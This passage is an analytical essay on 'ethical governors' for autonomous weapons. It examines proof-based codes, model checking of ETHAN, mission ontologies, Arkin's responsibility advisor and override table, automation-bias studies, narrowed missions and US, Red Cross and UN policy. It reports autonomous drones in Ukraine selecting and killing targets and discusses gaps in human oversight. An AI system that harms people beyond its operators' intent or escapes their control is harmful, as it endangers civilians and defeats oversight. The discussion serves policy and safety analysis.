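Their main example is an intensive care unit with two robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller from a second patient to save the hospital money. The researchers wrote four ethical codes and asked which ones provably lead to the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller. Only the code that rules out both acts does. The proof assumes that the robots meet their strict obligations, so it helps the overseers choose a code but doesn't show how reliably a robot will follow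 it.

Like Arkin's default prohibition, the proof requirement forbids any attack not shown to be permitted, but it doesn't have to treat unknown facts as false. Ordinary logical proof doesn't use negation as failure, so if the code permits an attack only when no cultural landmark is nearby, an incomplete map blocks the attack, as it does with explicit negation. A proof requirement can therefore secure Condition 1, that no relevant fact is missing, for every exception the code lists.

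Proof can't secure Condition 2, that the recorded facts are true. Suppose the hospital's inventory lists a ventilator as spare when a nurse has just connected it to a patient. The robot validly proves that it may switch off spare equipment, switches off the ventilator, and the patient stops breathing. Because the proof starts from the code, it also can't reveal an exception that the code leaves out, such as the one for prisoners aboard a convoy.

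Legal terms are no easier to define. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their method is useless if people can't formulate an ethical code, and they recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations unless experts can express the governing principles in clear English. The ban on excessive civilian harm arguably meets that condition, but nobody can prove that an attack complies with the ban without first deciding what counts as "excessive".

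There is also a danger in relying on proof, which Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. It ought to be that Jones, a surgeon, performs a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. He doesn't perform it.

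All four statements can be true together. In standard deontic logic, however, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so this is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "this attack is permissible". A robot that needed a proof before it fired would then have one for any target, even though the contradiction came from a surgeon's neglect of his duty and had nothing to do with the target. Bringsjord and colleagues note that other deontic logics can handle such cases, and they were working to adapt one. A designer could also have the robot stop if it detects a contradiction.

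### Checking every run of a program

Model checking is a way to prove that a program has a certain property by having a computer explore every state that a model of the program can reach. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes its use on ETHAN, a system that makes ethical choices for an unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as the rule against colliding with people. ETHAN then ranks the plans by how serious the violations are. The researchers verified that it chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse.

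Model checking would also suit Arkin's governor. If the blackboard could hold ten assertions, each present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. A computer could quickly confirm that the governor never permits an attack when "near a cultural landmark" is asserted. Model checking would probably also have exposed the missing branch for a failed proportionality search in the 2009 algorithm. The designers would have had to specify what the weapon gate does when no message arrives, because the checker needs a model of the gate. The default prohibition guarantees something only if the software works as designed, and model checking is a good way to find out whether it does.

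What the checker proves is relative to the robot's beliefs. Let $\Box$ mean "in every state the system can reach" and $\mathbf{B}$ mean "the robot believes that". These two claims look similar:

$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\text{landmark} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{fire}) \qquad\qquad \Box(\text{landmark} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{fire})$$

The checker can prove the claim on the left from the governor's program. The claim on the right needs a further premise, that the robot believes there is a landmark whenever there is one. That premise is false at the unmapped cemetery. ETHAN has the same limit. If the planner fails to label a route that would hit people, ETHAN may choose it without violating the property that the researchers verified.

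Dennis and Fisher propose separating the ethical decision from the gathering of evidence for it. An *ethical arbiter* makes the decision, using evidence from a set of *evidential reasoners* that each cover one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. Engineers can then verify the arbiter without verifying the accuracy of the evidence at the same time. This makes the work more manageable, but someone still has to verify that accuracy. They consider evidence gathering a particularly under-explored part of the field, because the published case studies used very simple methods or supplied the information ready-made.

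Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the model checking of ETHAN assumes a single context, which the designers have foreseen, and a single possible plan. The second point seems wrong, since ETHAN exists to choose among several plans. But the objection about context is fair, because a model contains only what its designers put into it. If they leave out ceasefires, for example, model checking can cover every state of the model without covering a ceasefire.

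### Mission orders that software can check

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and their colleagues start from the orders that commanders already give to human crews. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) represent a mission as a chart of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. The robot can move to the next step once it has succeeded at a goal, failed for good, or recognised that continuing would violate a constraint. One such constraint can require the robot to consult a human commander before using lethal force.

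The researchers translate the chart into an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations with logical rules. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which imminent constraint violations it can identify. Before launch, software can prove that the vehicles can complete the mission and that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint.

Commanders can read the chart that the software checks, which is an advantage over a file of logical formulas. An officer who reads "attack any convoy on this road" may remember that the enemy moves prisoners on it, so the chart can help with Condition 4, the listing of exceptions and effects. The proof helps less with recognition, because "can identify" is only an entry in the ontology. If someone records that an underwater drone can identify hospital ships, the proof succeeds even if the drone identifies them badly.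 Brutzman and colleagues say they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

They also had problems with the open-world assumption, which might seem safer. Their ontology language treats missing facts as unknown, so a rule meant to restrict a mission can lead the reasoner to infer new facts about it instead. Suppose a rule states that every lethal mission has an approving commander, and a mission file names none. The reasoner infers that some unnamed commander has approved the mission, rather than reporting an error. The language also allows two names to refer to one thing, so if a rule allows only one target and the file lists two, the reasoner may conclude that they are the same target.

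Brutzman and colleagues were exploring a different language, SHACL, which checks whether a file has the required entries. The closed-world assumption is right for this check because if the file is supposed to contain every approval, a missing approval should count as no approval.

### What an operator agrees to

Arkin's design involves people both before and during a mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a *responsibility advisor*, a program an operator must go through before launching the robot. The operator logs in, chooses a mission that a superior has approved, and reads a plain-language description of each obligation to use lethal force, along with related cases from the news. He must acknowledge the obligations one by one. He then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since his training and types his name to accept responsibility.

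In the published test, an experimenter played a naive user and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, the funeral and a re-enactment of a video in which an American helicopter crew kills a wounded man. The researchers left it to later experiments to test whether operators who read this text obey the law more often than those who don't.

The advisor may help with Condition 4 for the same reason a readable mission chart may. But the operator finishes using the advisor before the robot encounters anyone, so he accepts the rule about enemy musters without knowing whether the next muster the robot finds will be a funeral.

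The researchers also use "closed world assumption" in a second sense, to mean that people can know and perhaps inspect everything the robot believes. They infer that the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot are responsible for its actions, because those people controlled its beliefs. The argument excludes robots that learn. Bellaby (2021) considers those robots in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* and finds that their human operators are still responsible, but for decisions they can neither control nor reasonably expect to predict. Even when a robot doesn't learn, an operator can read its beliefs and still not know whether they are true.

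Once the mission starts, the robot doesn't need a person to approve each attack. The governor decides whether the weapons may fire, and an operator can reverse its decision:

| Governor's decision | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Does nothing | The weapons can't fire |
| Do not fire | Overrides | The weapons can fire |
| Fire | Does nothing | The weapons can fire |
| Fire | Overrides | The weapons can't fire |

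An operator can stop an attack immediately. An attack that the governor has forbidden can go ahead only if two people authorise it, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out this override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Operators then couldn't authorise wrongful attacks that the governor had forbidden, but the governor could still permit a wrongful attack itself, as it would at the unmapped cemetery.

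In the third row, the system treats a missing objection as consent, which is negation as failure applied to the operator. If he is distracted or an enemy has jammed his radio link, the system records no objection and the attack goes ahead. Requiring him to confirm each attack reverses the default, so the weapons don't fire unless he does. But an enemy can then disarm the robot by jamming the link, which is one reason armies want weapons that don't need one.

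### How often people correct the machine

A person who confirms each attack could in principle make up for a failure of any of the four conditions. He might know about the cemetery, see that the supposed rifle is a rake, recognise a surrender or remember the prisoners. How much he adds depends on whether he has independent evidence of whether the rule fits, and whether he acts on that evidence when it conflicts with the machine's output.

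Colin Holbrook, Alan Wagner and colleagues tested the second point in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Wagner had worked on the responsibility advisor. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian ally. They then saw one of the images without its symbol, classified it, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their classification a little under 60% of the time in one experiment and about two thirds of the time in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

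These were civilians relying on memory, with no way to check the answer, so trained soldiers with a live video feed might do better. But an older experiment suggests that access to good evidence isn't enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated aircraft's instruments with an automated aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they could see contradicted it and they had been told those instruments were fully reliable.

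How much people over-rely on AI seems to depend on their experience with it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore reduce over-reliance, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

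Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrongful. A reviewer with his own evidence would recognise 40 of the 50 if he worked alone. If he defers to the robot in 60% of those 40 cases, he stops only 16 wrongful attacks and the other 34 go ahead. A reviewer who has only the robot's map and labels may stop almost none, because the information that led the governor to permit the attacks also makes them look lawful to him.

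How much human confirmation adds also depends on the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that some Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must verify each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they mainly checked the target's sex, which is easy to confirm, and relied on Lavender to judge whether the target was a militant.

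In a better procedure, the reviewer would first reach his own verdict from a source the robot doesn't use, such as a call to someone in the village. The attack would go ahead only if the two verdicts agreed. This would take far longer than 20 seconds, so it suits attacks on buildings better than attacks on missiles.

### Narrowing the mission

Narrowing a robot's mission lets people decide in advance how it should handle a larger share of the situations it will face. Arkin's design already does this in part, since people specify its kill zones and target classes beforehand.

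A mission can be much narrower than the ones in Arkin's simulations. For example, a robot might be allowed to destroy only radar vehicles of one model on an uninhabited island, between two and four in the morning, after an aircraft has surveyed the whole island. The programmers know the situation they are writing for, so they can settle coverage before the robot leaves. Narrowing also helps with all four conditions. The survey makes the record nearly complete. Civilians hardly ever drive such vehicles, so false alarms are rare. The commander can judge proportionality himself, and an overlooked effect would reach few bystanders. Even closing the facts becomes more reasonable, because the robot has a nearly complete list of what is on the island.

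All of this is true as of the survey. A fishing crew may land to shelter from a storm, the radar operators may surrender, or friendly troops may capture the vehicles. Suppose boats arrive at random, on average one every ten hours. The probability that at least one has arrived $t$ hours after the survey is

$$1 - e^{-t/10}$$

That is about 10% after one hour, 45% after six and 91% after a day. A mission that ends soon after the survey is therefore much safer than one in which the robot waits for a target. The formula assumes that boats arrive independently, but if fighting breaks out on the mainland, a whole village may cross to the island at once.

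Limiting a mission only by location adds much less safety, as a reported case from Ukraine suggests. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones' Ukrainian maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In such a mission, distinction depends entirely on the person who selects the area and on nobody else entering it.

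The other case is a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to New York Times reporting relayed in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation* (Rosenquist, 2026), people programmed the drone to fly to the area and its onboard AI reportedly chose what to attack. Neither report mentions anything like an ethical governor, so the cases don't test Arkin's design. They do show armies using autonomous weapons with a limit on where they operate and apparently few other limits.

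Surrender is the hardest thing to settle in advance, and the most reliable way to avoid the problem is to choose targets with nobody in them. Many warships carry the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles, which can't surrender and have no civilian passengers. But the gun can still mistake something else for its target. During a naval exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing the practice target, though both crew members survived.

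### The comparison with human soldiers

Arkin could accept nearly all of this and still defend his robot, because he has never promised perfection. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he asks whether autonomous weapons could follow the law of war "as well as or better than soldiers", and gives several reasons to expect that they eventually could. They would have better sensors, no need to defend themselves, and no anger or fear. They could also watch the soldiers they serve with and report violations, which might itself reduce violations.

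He adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. This tendency may have contributed to the deaths of 290 people in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's system recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The represented situation was right about the aircraft's flight and those crew members were wrong, the reverse of the unmapped cemetery example.

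Soldiers don't set a very high standard. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin has cited, about one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating noncombatants, and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger who fought in Afghanistan, still makes a case for human judgment. But surveys and memoirs don't show how often soldiers attack the wrong people when they have the chance to, which is the figure Arkin's argument depends on.

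A fair comparison would put soldiers and robots in matched situations, with the same mixture of fighters and civilians, and investigators would know who was who. Some situations would have to be unknown to the robot's designers beforehand. The investigators would count wrongful attacks, lawful attacks not made, and friendly troops lost as a result of those omissions. Suppose soldiers attack wrongly in 2% of encounters and robots in 1%. Investigators would need about 2,300 encounters for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Armies could stage many of these encounters in exercises, though role players would probably be less frightened and more predictable than people in a real war.

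No such comparison appears to exist. Arkin's 2017 paper gives no comparative data and describes ethical autonomy as in the "very early stages of basic research" and likely "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. His claim is therefore a forecast supported by some good reasons.

Whether the robot is the better choice also depends on which humans it is compared with. An operator who controls an unarmoured drone from another country is in no danger either, and he can use the same sensors. Several of Arkin's reasons support removing soldiers from the battlefield but not removing their judgment. Arkin and colleagues note that their system could warn an operator in direct control of a weapon that he is about to violate a constraint. If a remote operator with such warnings killed fewer civilians than the autonomous robot, the robot could be the worse choice even if it outperformed an infantryman.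 Article 57 of the 1977 Protocol arguably supports this comparison too, since it requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing their means of attack.

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less total harm either. If cheap robots halve the rate from 2% to 1% but lead an army to make 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, wrongful attacks rise from 20 to 30.

### What governments require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.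 That comes close to a default prohibition for narrow missions, but it depends on the weapon detecting that it has left the conditions its operators intended.

Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials generally review autonomous designs, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original 2012 version's list of reasons such weapons can fail, which includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

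The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, followed by yearly reviews. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". Arkin's rule would have a robot stop using lethal force in those conditions. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a lawmaker who questioned the planned revision credited the existing policy with ensuring, among other things, that the weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow for termination.

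In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended much stricter limits. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and any that target people. That would rule out Arkin's robot in the funeral scenario whatever its map contained. For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to places without civilians. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

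Other governments describe the human role in different terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, reports that the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" and that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Neither phrase specifies whether the person must have evidence that the machine doesn't have. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

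On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.
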